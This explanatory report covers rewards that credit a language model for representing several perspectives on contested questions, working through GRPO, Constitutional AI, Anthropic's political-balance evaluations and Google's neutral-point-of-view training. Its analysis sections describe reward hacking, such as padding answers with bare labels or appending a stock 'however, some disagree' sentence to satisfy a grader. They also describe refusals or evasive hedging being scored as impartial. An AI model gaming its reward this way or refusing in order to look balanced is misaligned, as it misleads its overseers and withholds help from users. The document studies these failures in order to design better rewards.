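# Reward signals that credit perspective coverage in language model training

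## What a reward for covering perspectives has to measure

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first train a model to predict text and then train it to give good answers. Much of this later training uses rewards. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is usually meant to measure helpfulness or correctness. Some researchers and companies have instead tried rewards that rise when an answer to a contested question represents more of the views people hold, or represents them more fairly. They hope the model will lay out a dispute without quietly settling it for the reader. This risks reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving what the designers meant to measure.

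Take the question whether the United States should lower its drinking age from 21 to 18. Suppose that people hold six perspectives on it, a perspective being a position together with the reason people give for it. Some would keep the limit at 21 because it prevents road deaths, others because alcohol harms a brain that is still developing. Some would lower it because 18-year-olds can vote and enlist, others because young people drink more safely in a bar than in hiding. A fifth camp would leave the matter to each state, and a sixth would allow beer and wine at 18 but not spirits, on the ground that spirits do more harm. The list is an invention for illustration, and so are these three answers:

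- One-sided: "The age should stay at 21. Young drivers crash more often than older ones, and a lower limit would put more of them on the road after drinking."
- Two-sided: "Those who would keep the limit at 21 point to the roads, where inexperience and alcohol together kill young drivers and their passengers. Those who would lower it reply that an 18-year-old can vote, sign a contract and join the army, and that the law should trust the same person with a beer."
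- A list of labels: "There are many angles to consider: road safety, brain health, personal freedom, states' rights, religion, tourism, tax revenue, policing, tradition and the example of other countries."

Most people who wanted to understand the dispute would pick the two-sided answer. The design of the reward determines whether training makes that answer more likely.

### How a reward changes what a model writes

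Researchers call the model being trained the policy, written π. It assigns a probability π(y\|x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. Training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate target answers. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) expresses this as minimising the average of −log π(y\*\|x), where y\* is the target answer, which makes the target as probable as possible. Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write the targets, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the policy's own answers.

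The score can come from a reward model, a second model that learns from human or AI judgments. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which people rank several answers to the same prompt and the reward model learns from the rankings. It fits its scores r so that σ(r(y) − r(y′)), a number between 0 and 1, predicts how likely a person is to prefer y to y′. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rule-based reward replaces the learned judgment with a stated rule, which might check the final result of a mathematics problem or count the perspectives in an answer to a contested question.

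Either kind of score can then enter the same objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the answers that the policy samples. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers, so it penalises the policy for writing things that the reference model would seldom have written. The coefficient β sets how strong this penalty is. The penalty keeps the text fluent and the behaviour recognisable, but it does not distinguish good drift from bad.

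Many recent systems pursue this objective with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores them all, and computes for each answer i an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The algorithm clips each update to limit how far a single step can move the policy.

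Suppose the three drinking-age answers form a group, and each gets one point for each of the six perspectives it at least names. The one-sided answer gets 1 and the two-sided answer 2. The list gets 4, for road safety, brain health, personal freedom and states' rights. The mean is 2.33 and the standard deviation 1.25, which gives advantages of −1.07, −0.27 and +1.34. (Dividing by n − 1 instead of n in the standard deviation gives −0.87, −0.22 and +1.09; *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, though the signs do not.) Training now makes the two-sided answer less likely, even though it names twice as many perspectives as the one-sided answer, because the list's score raises the mean above 2.

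In its basic form, GRPO also gives every token (word fragment) in an answer the same advantage. The list's high score therefore reinforces "tourism" and "tax revenue" as much as "road safety", although the first two labels matched nothing. If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal for that prompt.

### Overton pluralism and the worry about narrowing

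The goal of covering perspectives is usually called Overton pluralism, a term from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for pluralistic alignment. A response meets this goal if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question. *Position* defines a reasonable answer as one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or one with which "significant swaths of the population would agree". The set of these answers is the question's Overton window, a term borrowed from political science, where it means the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. *Position* distinguishes Overton pluralism from steerable pluralism, where a model takes on a particular perspective on request, and from distributional pluralism, where a model gives each answer about as often as some population does.

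Part of the motive was a worry that ordinary preference training narrows the range of views. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derived this effect from the objective above. If a share p of raters prefers answer y to the only alternative, the optimal policy gives y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · p^(1/β). Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1 the exponent is 10, so if the reference model gives both answers equal probability, an 80/20 split among raters becomes a 99.9999/0.0001 split in the policy's answers.

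Measurements support this. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with those of survey respondents, before and after such training. For Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained models to favour one side of cultural-value disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all the held-out multiple-choice questions. They also became worse at taking the opposite side when instructed to, largely because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. The experiment used a single one-sided signal, whereas commercial training mixes many signals.

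The theorem and the survey comparisons don't quite show that a single answer contains fewer views, because they concern what a model does across many samples. A model that always gives the same answer could still include many views in it. In *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford, Sorensen (2025) reported from forthcoming work that current post-training increases Overton pluralism while often reducing distributional pluralism. He suggested that people seldom write many-sided answers on the internet, so a model trained only to predict text seldom does either, and that preference training helps to the extent that people like such answers. People also like assertive answers, which has the opposite effect. The better argument for a dedicated reward is that models still leave out a great deal, and we need a measure to say how much.

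### Coverage, and why extra text never lowers it

Coverage is the share of the relevant perspectives that an answer represents. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write it as a ratio of sets:

coverage = (relevant perspectives that the answer represents) / (all relevant perspectives)

On the lenient count the one-sided answer covers 1/6 of the perspectives on the drinking age, the two-sided answer 2/6 and the list 4/6. (Dividing by six leaves the GRPO advantages as they were, since the formula cancels any constant factor.)

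*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage using human ratings. The study asked 1,208 Americans for their views on 60 questions, grouped them by which of one another's statements they agreed with, and had them rate how well answers from eight models represented their own perspective. A viewpoint counted as covered if its group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, and the best answers from all eight together reached only 0.69. Those models date from 2024 and 2025. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.4 on an automated adaptation of the benchmark, where it scored just 0.44 even when explicitly asked for several perspectives.

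So there is room for training to help. The trouble starts when the ratio becomes the reward. Coverage is what statisticians call a recall measure: it asks how much of a target set an answer has found and ignores whatever else the answer contains. The question fixes the denominator. A further sentence may add a match to the numerator or add nothing, but it cannot undo a match that an earlier sentence made. Coverage therefore never falls as an answer grows. (Human raters are a partial exception, since someone might feel less well represented once their view sits in a crowd.)

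The companion measure, precision, is the share of an answer's perspectives that belong to the relevant set. Wu and Bodhwani call it validity. The two-sided answer scores 2/2 and the list scores 4/10. A reward for coverage alone does not penalise irrelevant perspectives. It encourages lists in particular because a two-word label can earn as much as a thirty-word argument, and a policy that samples answers at random will find labels more easily.

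The objective then magnifies the difference. Its optimum multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), so with β at 0.1 the gap between 4/6 and 2/6 raises the odds of the list over the two-sided answer about 28-fold. The penalty for drift may do little to prevent this, because models readily produce formulaic answers even without a new reward. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) found that merely prompting for several views often produced a rigid template beginning "On one hand". When Fu and colleagues removed the term against repetition from their coverage reward, answers kept getting longer during training.

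### Fairness of representation

Coverage measures whether a perspective is present. Fairness of representation measures whether the perspectives in an answer get comparable accuracy, depth and strength of argument. The two-sided answer scores well on fairness because it gives each camp a real reason in about the same space, but it covers only a third of the perspectives. The one-sided answer would have the opposite problem if it included the sentence "Others mention brain health, adulthood, supervised drinking, states' rights, or a limit for spirits only." Its coverage would rise from 1/6 to 6/6 on a lenient count, but its fairness would be poor because one camp would have an argument and the other five would have a few words each.

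The list of labels treats all its perspectives alike because it explains none of them. A fairness measure that only compares perspectives with one another would reward such a list, so it also needs to require a minimum depth. Fairness also shouldn't mean making every position look equally well supported. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance when designers draw the Overton window badly, and suggest that a model might state how much support each answer has. Accuracy has to include how well an answer represents the state of the evidence, because an even-handed answer could otherwise be misleading.

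Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer some evidence that models with broader coverage are not always more even-handed. Across seven models and 15 political questions, the models with higher coverage tended to be those that people in an earlier study had judged more politically slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality). With seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, and perceived slant is not the same as unfair representation. Still, their explanation is plausible: a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most views.

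### Four choices in every such reward

Anyone who builds a reward for covering perspectives has to decide who supplies the relevant perspectives, what counts as representing one, how to account for fairness, and how much to penalize extra text.

Whoever supplies the list of perspectives limits what training can achieve. An answer gets no credit for a view missing from the list, however well it explains that view, and full credit for a spurious view that is on it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues drew their viewpoints from the votes of American participants. PluralEval, a benchmark described in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), extracts opinions from crowd discussions and clusters them. A developer could also write the list, or have a language model write it. For any list, Wu and Bodhwani would ask who proposed the views, who judged them defensible, and what happened when the judges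 disagreed. Someone must also decide whether rare views count as much as common ones. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' gun-control example, an answer that covers two of six viewpoints scores 0.33 if all count equally and about 0.66 if each is weighted by the number of people who hold it.

What counts as representing a perspective matters even more for the drinking-age answers. Suppose that a bare label no longer earns a point and the answer must also give the reason:

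| Answer | Points if a label is enough | Advantage | Points if a reason is necessary | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 1 | −1.07 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-sided | 2 | −0.27 | 2 | +1.22 |
| List of labels | 4 | +1.34 | 0 | −1.22 |

The texts and the six perspectives are the same, but training now pushes in the opposite direction. The strict rule is harder to apply, though, and software has to apply it. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question from a pool of about 144,000 questions, so a single pass through the pool produces about nine million answers, far too many for people to read. Designers instead use measures of sentence similarity, models that test whether one text implies another, or a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's answers. Judge models can do well. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a participant's written view and example ratings,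 it predicted ratings that produced scores with a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human ones. Wu and Bodhwani advise particular care with perspectives unfamiliar to the judge, and those are often the ones a coverage reward is meant to protect.

A reward can include fairness as a separate term, as a comparison between the best- and worst-served groups, or as part of a judge's overall impression. If it leaves fairness out, a one-sided answer with an added sentence mentioning other views gets the full reward.

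A coverage reward doesn't discourage extra text unless its designers add a penalty. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring validity and removing duplicates, so that irrelevant views lower the score and paraphrases do not count twice. A direct penalty on length is simpler, but it most strongly discourages giving reasons, which take up most of the space in a fair answer. Other parts of training can also favor longer answers. Reward models can learn from human ratings to score long answers higher, and *OR Else* cites an analysis that found a bias towards longer responses in GRPO's objective.

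## Anthropic: a written principle of balance as the reward

A developer can write one general sentence about balance and let a language model decide which answers fit it, without listing the perspectives on every question. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has trained its chatbots this way. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, originally to make a model harmless without human labels for harmful answers. Anthropic later applied it to principles that members of the public had voted for, and to a set of character traits that includes political balance.

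### How a sentence becomes a score

A constitution here is a list of short instructions for choosing between two answers. Suppose one instruction asks for the more balanced answer, and the policy has written the one-sided and the two-sided answers on the drinking age. A judge model, which Bai and colleagues call the "feedback model", receives the question, the instruction and both answers, labelled (A) and (B). The prompt ends with "The answer is:", and the software records the model's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" as the next words. If these are 0.08 for the one-sided answer and 0.72 for the two-sided one, dividing each by their sum gives 0.1 and 0.9.

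Labels like these train a reward model, which Bai and colleagues call the preference model. The usual loss for this pair is smallest when σ(r(two-sided) − r(one-sided)) equals 0.9, which puts the two scores ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points, apart. With a hard label, which records only that the two-sided answer won, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels, such as the 0.9 here, than from hard ones. But when they let the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to write more extreme responses. They therefore clamped these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the gap to about 0.4 points.

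In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the policy on the preference model's scores, without using the feedback model or the written principle. The scores reflect human judgments of helpfulness as well as the constitution, because Bai and colleagues mixed 135,296 of these judgments with 182,831 comparisons labelled by the feedback model.

The principle doesn't list perspectives, define what counts as representing one or penalize length. The feedback model decides these matters implicitly each time it compares two responses. Under a principle of balance, it could reasonably prefer the list of labels to the two-sided answer because the list names more sides, or reject the list because it explains none of them.

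A single principle also has less influence than the example suggests. Bai and colleagues drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, and found that this made the preference model more robust than using the same one throughout. But the preference model isn't given the principle behind each label, so for similar pairs its prediction tends towards the average label. If one principle in a constitution of 75 produced a label of 0.9 for the two-sided answer and the other 74 produced 0.5, the average would be 0.505, and the gap in scores would shrink from 2.2 points to 0.02. Real principles usually do favour one answer, and a principle that rewards concise answers might well favour the one-sided one.

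### Collective Constitutional AI

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) built a constitution of 75 principles from the views of the American public. They recruited 1,002 adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had not come across generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals.

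The idea of balance came partly from the researchers, who had started the vote with 21 statements of their own, including one on the need for care in balancing both sides of controversial political issues. They doubt that their statements changed the outcome much, given how many participants added.

The researchers chose statements by what Polis calls group-aware consensus. The software sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. The researchers set the cutoff at 0.723 so that the new constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and just miss the cutoff. The selection kept calls for balance and objectivity but excluded proposals that divided the groups,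 such as one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

The most relevant principle combines statements from three participants. One asked for "both sides of the political spectrum", and the other two asked for all sides. Under the merged principle, the feedback model should prefer the response with "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". For a question about the drinking age, that means covering six perspectives rather than two.

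Huang and colleagues then used the method of Bai and colleagues to train two models, one with the Public constitution and the other with a Standard constitution of 58 principles that Anthropic had written for Claude. Everything else was the same, including the pretraining data, the human helpfulness data, the training prompts, the number of steps and the random seeds.

The two models were almost equally capable. The Public model scored 72.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 72.4% for the Standard model, and 85.6% against 85.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Human raters found them about equally helpful. They rated the Standard model slightly more harmless, a difference that Huang and colleagues describe as only just statistically significant.

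The Public model did better on social bias. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) includes questions that give too little information for an answer, such as which of two people of different ages was forgetful, and tests whether a model falls back on a stereotype. The Public model had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions, with a comparatively large drop for disability, which the Public constitution mentions explicitly. Part of the improvement could come from the model being more willing to decline, since "unknown" is the correct answer to such questions.

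The test of political leaning shows signs of that readiness. OpinionQA compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. The two models did not differ measurably in where they fell on that spectrum. But the Public model matched every group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model did, which Huang and colleagues attribute to more frequent refusals to give an opinion. A feedback model might reasonably rate a refusal as impartial, even though a refusal covers no perspectives.

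When a question had a well-supported answer, the Public model was often more forthcoming. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landings were real, while the Standard model declined to take a view. Two of the researchers wrote the prompts for these examples to bring out differences between the constitutions, so the examples don't show how common those differences are.

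The design can't isolate the effect of the balance principle. It compares two whole constitutions that share roughly half their concepts, and the Public one contains several similar principles, such as choosing the answer that is most fair and impartial, most unbiased and objective, or most ready to acknowledge more than one correct answer. Both models were also trained on the same set of harmful prompts, so the feedback model seldom applied the principle to replies to ordinary contested questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that prompts tailored to the constitution might have worked better.

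Huang and colleagues did not compare a model trained with the principle of balance to one trained without it, nor did they measure the coverage of answers to contested questions. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether a model follows its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to craft and evaluate constitutions, still described adherence to a specific principle as uninvestigated. It also cites earlier work in which specific principles steered fine-grained behaviour better than general ones. A principle of balance therefore probably has some effect, but Huang and colleagues' experiment gives no estimate of its size.

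### Character training

With Claude 3, in 2024, Anthropic began to reward answers for matching written traits. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes the procedure. The company first drafts a list of traits. Claude then generates user messages relevant to a trait, writes several answers to each message with the traits in view, and ranks them by how well they match. A preference model trained on these rankings supplies the reward. Because the messages suit the traits, this procedure avoids the mismatch between prompts and principles in the collective experiment. Anthropic's researchers check how each trait changes the model's behaviour and adjust the list by hand.

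Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) gives examples of political traits on which the company had trained models since early 2024, written in the first person. One reads, "I try to understand and explain different perspectives with nuance." Another has Claude answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". A third has it discuss different views on subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides.

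These traits reward different things. The two-sided answer on the drinking age explains perspectives and reveals no leaning. The list of labels and the sentence "This is a complicated issue on which people disagree" would reveal no leaning either. Only the trait about explaining perspectives distinguishes the three, so its weight in the ranking matters a great deal.

Anthropic has not published that weight. Its two posts omit the full list of traits, how Claude's rankings combine conflicting traits, and how much the character score counts relative to rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. They mention no length penalty and do not compare models trained with and without the political traits. Claude's system prompt, the instructions it receives at the start of every conversation on claude.ai, also asks for balance. Anthropic has found that these instructions can make a substantial difference,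 so an even-handed answer from the public chatbot is weak evidence about the reward.

### The Paired Prompts evaluation

The same post introduced an automated version of Paired Prompts, a test of whether a model treats requests from opposing political sides alike. Anthropic published it as an evaluation and has not described using its scores as a training reward. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mainly from American politics, including requests for essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. A pair on the drinking age might be one request for a persuasive essay in favour of 21 and another for an essay in favour of 18.

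A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied three criteria:

- Even-handedness: whether both requests get help of similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and bullet points for the other would earn a low score.
- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side, through qualifications such as "however" and "although" or by presenting the opposing view outright.
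- Refusals: whether the model declines to help.

Because a Claude model was grading Claude models, Anthropic repeated part of the grading with other models as graders. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92% of individual pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The correlation between Sonnet's and GPT-5's overall results was 0.86 for even-handedness and 0.76 for opposing perspectives. Both correlations are imprecise because the comparison included only six models.

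High agreement shows that graders are consistent, but they could still share a mistake. Their disagreements are more informative. In the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. Claude, as a grader, failed such pairs for lack of substance. The two graders applied the same written criterion, but only GPT-5 sometimes gave vague answers credit, so training a policy with GPT-5 as the grader would have rewarded some of those answers.

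Human judgments add another reason for caution. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray (2026) had people with opposing views rate AI answers to politically charged Reddit questions on 20 controversial issues. The default answers of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not. Stray also found that an answer could win high approval from both sides on every issue. His test measures how people receive an answer to one question, while Anthropic's measures how similarly a model treats two opposite requests, so a model could do well on one and poorly on the other.

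### Fairness without coverage

The results from November 2025 separate fairness from coverage more clearly than most experiments do:

| Model | Even-handedness | Answers acknowledging opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not among the top four |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not among the top four |
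| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

(Anthropic first published 28% as Sonnet 4.5's figure for opposing perspectives and corrected it to 35% eleven days later.)

Google's Gemini had the highest even-handedness score, although it was not among the models that most often mentioned the other side. This is possible because even-handedness compares two answers, while the other criterion applies to each answer separately. A model that writes equally excellent essays for a drinking age of 21 and for one of 18 treats the camps fairly, even if each essay covers only one perspective. Meta's Llama 4 had the opposite profile. It acknowledged opposing views nearly as often as Grok 4 did, but scored 30 points lower on even-handedness.

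Neither column measures coverage. The criterion for opposing perspectives comes closer because it assesses the answer's content, but it measures only whether the other side appears at all. It doesn't count the four remaining perspectives on the drinking age. A high score isn't always desirable either. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay may want one side argued well, and a paragraph of objections could make the essay less persuasive.

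Newer Claude models mention opposing views more often. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely to do so than Opus 4.7. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported rates of 75.8% for Opus 5 and 59.5% for Opus 4.8, both on claude.ai with its system prompt. These rates may not be comparable with the 46% for Opus 4.1, because Anthropic updates the evaluation between models.

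Opus 5 also improved on even-handedness and refused less often. The largest improvement in even-handedness came without the system prompt, which makes it better evidence of a change in the model itself. That improvement was mostly on requests to argue for a position, where Opus 4.8 had more often given one side a fuller answer or added disclaimers to only one side. Anthropic infers that the model became fairer without engaging less. The card doesn't attribute the change to character training or any other part of training.

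### What would happen if the evaluation became the reward

Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions, so other developers can train on them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new pairs across the evaluation's topic categories and task types, then fine-tuned a model on answers written from specified editorial perspectives. The training used target answers and no reward, so the model had no score to exploit.

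A reward for opposing perspectives would be easy to exploit. A policy could add "However, some people disagree, although the issue is complex" to the one-sided answer on the drinking age. That sentence contains both words the grader checks for but doesn't explain why anyone disagrees. If the reference model would add such a sentence to 5% of its one-sided answers and the reward gives one point for it, the optimal policy with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. The sentence then appears in 99.9% of those answers. A real explanation of the other side would earn the same point, but the policy already produces the stock sentence and can attach it to any topic.

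Constitutional AI has produced stock phrases before. Bai and colleagues found that models trained for too long began to tell users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. The preference model had presumably learned to associate kindness with good answers, and the policy learned to use kind wording that fit any reply. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and drawing on many principles both seemed to help, though the researchers judged these effects by reading samples.

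The even-handedness criterion is harder to satisfy with one sentence, because the grader compares the substance of two answers. A model could still satisfy it by treating both sides equally badly. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that rewarding balanced rhetoric alone pushes a model towards hedging, refusals and both-sides framing. Their reward for such prompts therefore multiplies a balance score by a helpfulness score, so an unhelpful answer gets no reward, however neutral its tone. Adding the scores would let a perfectly balanced but evasive answer keep all its points for balance.

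They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on about 500 prompts with this reward and another 500 with a reward for helpfulness alone. On their own test, the model's score for symmetrical rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 for the evaluation, so the gains aren't specific to the judge used in training. These figures compare the untrained model with the full method, so they don't show how much the multiplication contributed. Neither score measures how many perspectives an answer includes.

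## Google: a reward model trained on 300 rated answers

A developer can train a reward model to predict people's ratings of good and bad answers, instead of writing down a principle of balance. A team at Google and Google DeepMind tried this with only 300 answers. *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, March 2025) first described the work, and the peer-reviewed version came out that November as *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL*. Both versions report the same results, but only the first names the models. The policy was PaLM 2, an older Google model, with about 20 billion parameters, and the main judge was Gemini 1.5.

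Hoffmann and colleagues wanted a model that answers questions on sensitive topics from a "neutral point of view", a term from Wikipedia's editorial policy. That policy asks editors to describe disputes without taking part in them, and to give views space in proportion to their support. The researchers changed it in one respect by not ranking scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones, because they wanted readers to understand why other people disagree with them. They excluded topics with a scientific consensus, where this change would risk false balance.

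### The rated answers

Four writers produced questions and answers on 89 topics that are controversial in the United States, such as abortion, school uniforms and the drinking age. The writers differed in religion, ethnic background and country of residence, though all were between 20 and 40. They gathered sources for each answer, and some also asked friends or relatives with radically different views to explain those views. Two colleagues usually read each draft and commented on problems such as missing arguments and loaded words. The writer then revised the draft, and the team dropped any example that the colleagues still hadn't approved after two rounds of revision.

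The writers also produced deliberately one-sided answers, alternating between positions they held and positions they opposed. This was much faster than writing neutral answers, and they found it cathartic. Every writer reported some distress or loss of motivation during the project. The team suspects this came from having to argue for positions the writers fundamentally rejected.

Fourteen annotators then rated the answers from 0 to 5, with three to five people scoring each one. The average became the answer's score:

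| Average score | Meaning | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Covers only one perspective, or uses insulting language | 88 |
| Above 1, up to 2 | Blatantly not neutral | 20 |
| Above 2, below 3 | Neutral but uninformative, or subtly not neutral | 20 |
| 3 to below 4 | Neutral, but the style could improve | 40 |
| 4 to 5 | Neutral and well written | 132 |

The annotators largely agreed, with 90% of their ratings within one point of the average. An answer that scored at least 3 counted as neutral.

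Four of the answers concern the drinking age. The one that scored 0 is a complaint that Americans can buy a gun, enlist and vote before they can drink. The one that scored 2 is calmer but still one-sided, mentioning a strong movement for a lower limit and noting that most countries use 18. The one that scored 4 gives a reason for each side, setting the other rights of 18-year-olds against the need to protect young people from alcohol. The highest-scoring answer, at 4.33, gives more specific reasons: a limit of 21 reduces drinking and drug use, alcohol may interfere with the development of the frontal lobes, and 18 is the age of legal adulthood.

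That last answer covers two of the six perspectives in this report's invented list, brain development and adulthood, and omits road deaths, supervised drinking, states' rights and a separate limit for spirits. A high score therefore requires explaining the main sides fairly, but not covering many perspectives. The invented list of labels would probably score between 2 and 3, below the two-sided answer, because it is neutral but uninformative. But only 20 of the 300 answers fall in that range, some of them because of subtle bias, so the reward model had few neutral but uninformative answers to learn from.

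### From ratings to a reward

A model that can adjust all 20 billion of its parameters may simply memorise 300 examples. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used a method from *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024). The method freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-4 adapter trains only 2 × 4 × 4,096 = 32,768. The reward model's whole adapter had about 4 million parameters, or 0.02% of the model.

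This first adapter turned PaLM 2 into a pointwise reward model, which learns from one rated answer at a time, whereas Anthropic's preference model learned from pairs. Sidahmed and colleagues describe a classifier-style loss for this purpose. In its standard form it is

loss = −[p · log q + (1 − p) · log(1 − q)]

where p is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and q = σ(r) is the reward model's score r converted to a number between 0 and 1. For the complaint that people rated 0, a q of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30 and a q of 0.1 a loss of only 0.11, so training pushes its score down.

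Hoffmann and colleagues do not specify whether p was the yes-or-no label or the average rating divided by 5. With the yes-or-no label, the drinking-age answers rated 4 and 4.33 would both have a target of 1, so the loss would not favor the more detailed one. With the scaled average, their targets would be 0.80 and 0.87.

The finished reward model had an AUC of 99.3%, meaning it scored a randomly chosen neutral answer above a randomly chosen non-neutral one 99.3% of the time. This figure may partly reflect memorisation, because the model was trained on all 300 answers. The task was also fairly easy, since most of the non-neutral answers were blatant.

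The policy was a second adapter on another copy of PaLM 2. Reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise the reward model's score, with the usual penalty for drift. Sidahmed and colleagues write the objective as the average of (1 − β) · r − β · KL. Dividing by 1 − β gives the objective from the first section, with β/(1 − β) as the coefficient on the KL term. Unlike GRPO, their algorithm trains a separate value model to estimate the expected reward. This estimate serves a similar purpose to the group's mean in GRPO.

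In the most successful version, the policy's adapter was first trained with supervised fine-tuning on the 132 answers rated 4 or higher. These came from the same 300, so this version needed no extra data.

### Why one-sided answers are useful

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate every answer in its training data, good or bad, so including the complaint about guns and voting would teach the model to write complaints. The fine-tuned models could therefore use only the 132 best answers.

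Training the reward model requires bad answers. If p were 1 for every example, the model could minimise its loss by giving every answer the same very high score, and the policy could learn nothing from that reward. The reward model learns from one-sided answers which differences should lower the score. These answers are also easier to produce, because they need no rounds of critique to reach neutrality. Hoffmann and colleagues did not train a reward model with fewer one-sided answers, so it is unknown how much they contribute.

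### Results

The test used 1,190 new questions, made by applying ten templates to the 89 training topics and 30 others, such as gerrymandering and nuclear energy. Gemini 1.5 judged whether each answer was neutral. Two other automated judges checked for features that linguists had found to separate adequate answers from excellent ones. "Supportive details" are facts, statistics, examples or historical context that back up the main arguments. "Oversimplification" means reducing a complex dispute to a crude dichotomy or a sweeping generalisation.

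The table gives the results for the training topics when a short instruction before each question defined the neutral point of view. "Best of 10" sampled ten answers from PaLM 2, without training it further, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest.

| Method | Neutral | Supportive details | Oversimplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 80.6% | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| Adapter RL without fine-tuning | 83.6% | 44.4% | 27.3% |
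| Best of 10 | 87.1% | 69.8% | 15.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 94.9% | 80.0% | 42.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, then full RLHF | 96.8% | 84.1% | 37.8% |
| Adapter fine-tuning | 96.9% | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Adapter fine-tuning, then adapter RL | 99.0% | 84.9% | 8.3% |

Fine-tuning an adapter on 132 good answers produced most of the gain in neutrality, and reinforcement learning then added about two percentage points. It improved depth more, raising the share of answers with supportive details from 58.3% to 84.9% and cutting oversimplification from 31.2% to 8.3%.

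The adapters also generalised better. On the 30 new topics, 86.0% of the best method's answers had supportive details, slightly more than on the training topics. Full RLHF fell from 84.1% to 62.9%, and full fine-tuning from 80.0% to 53.7%. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret these drops as overfitting.

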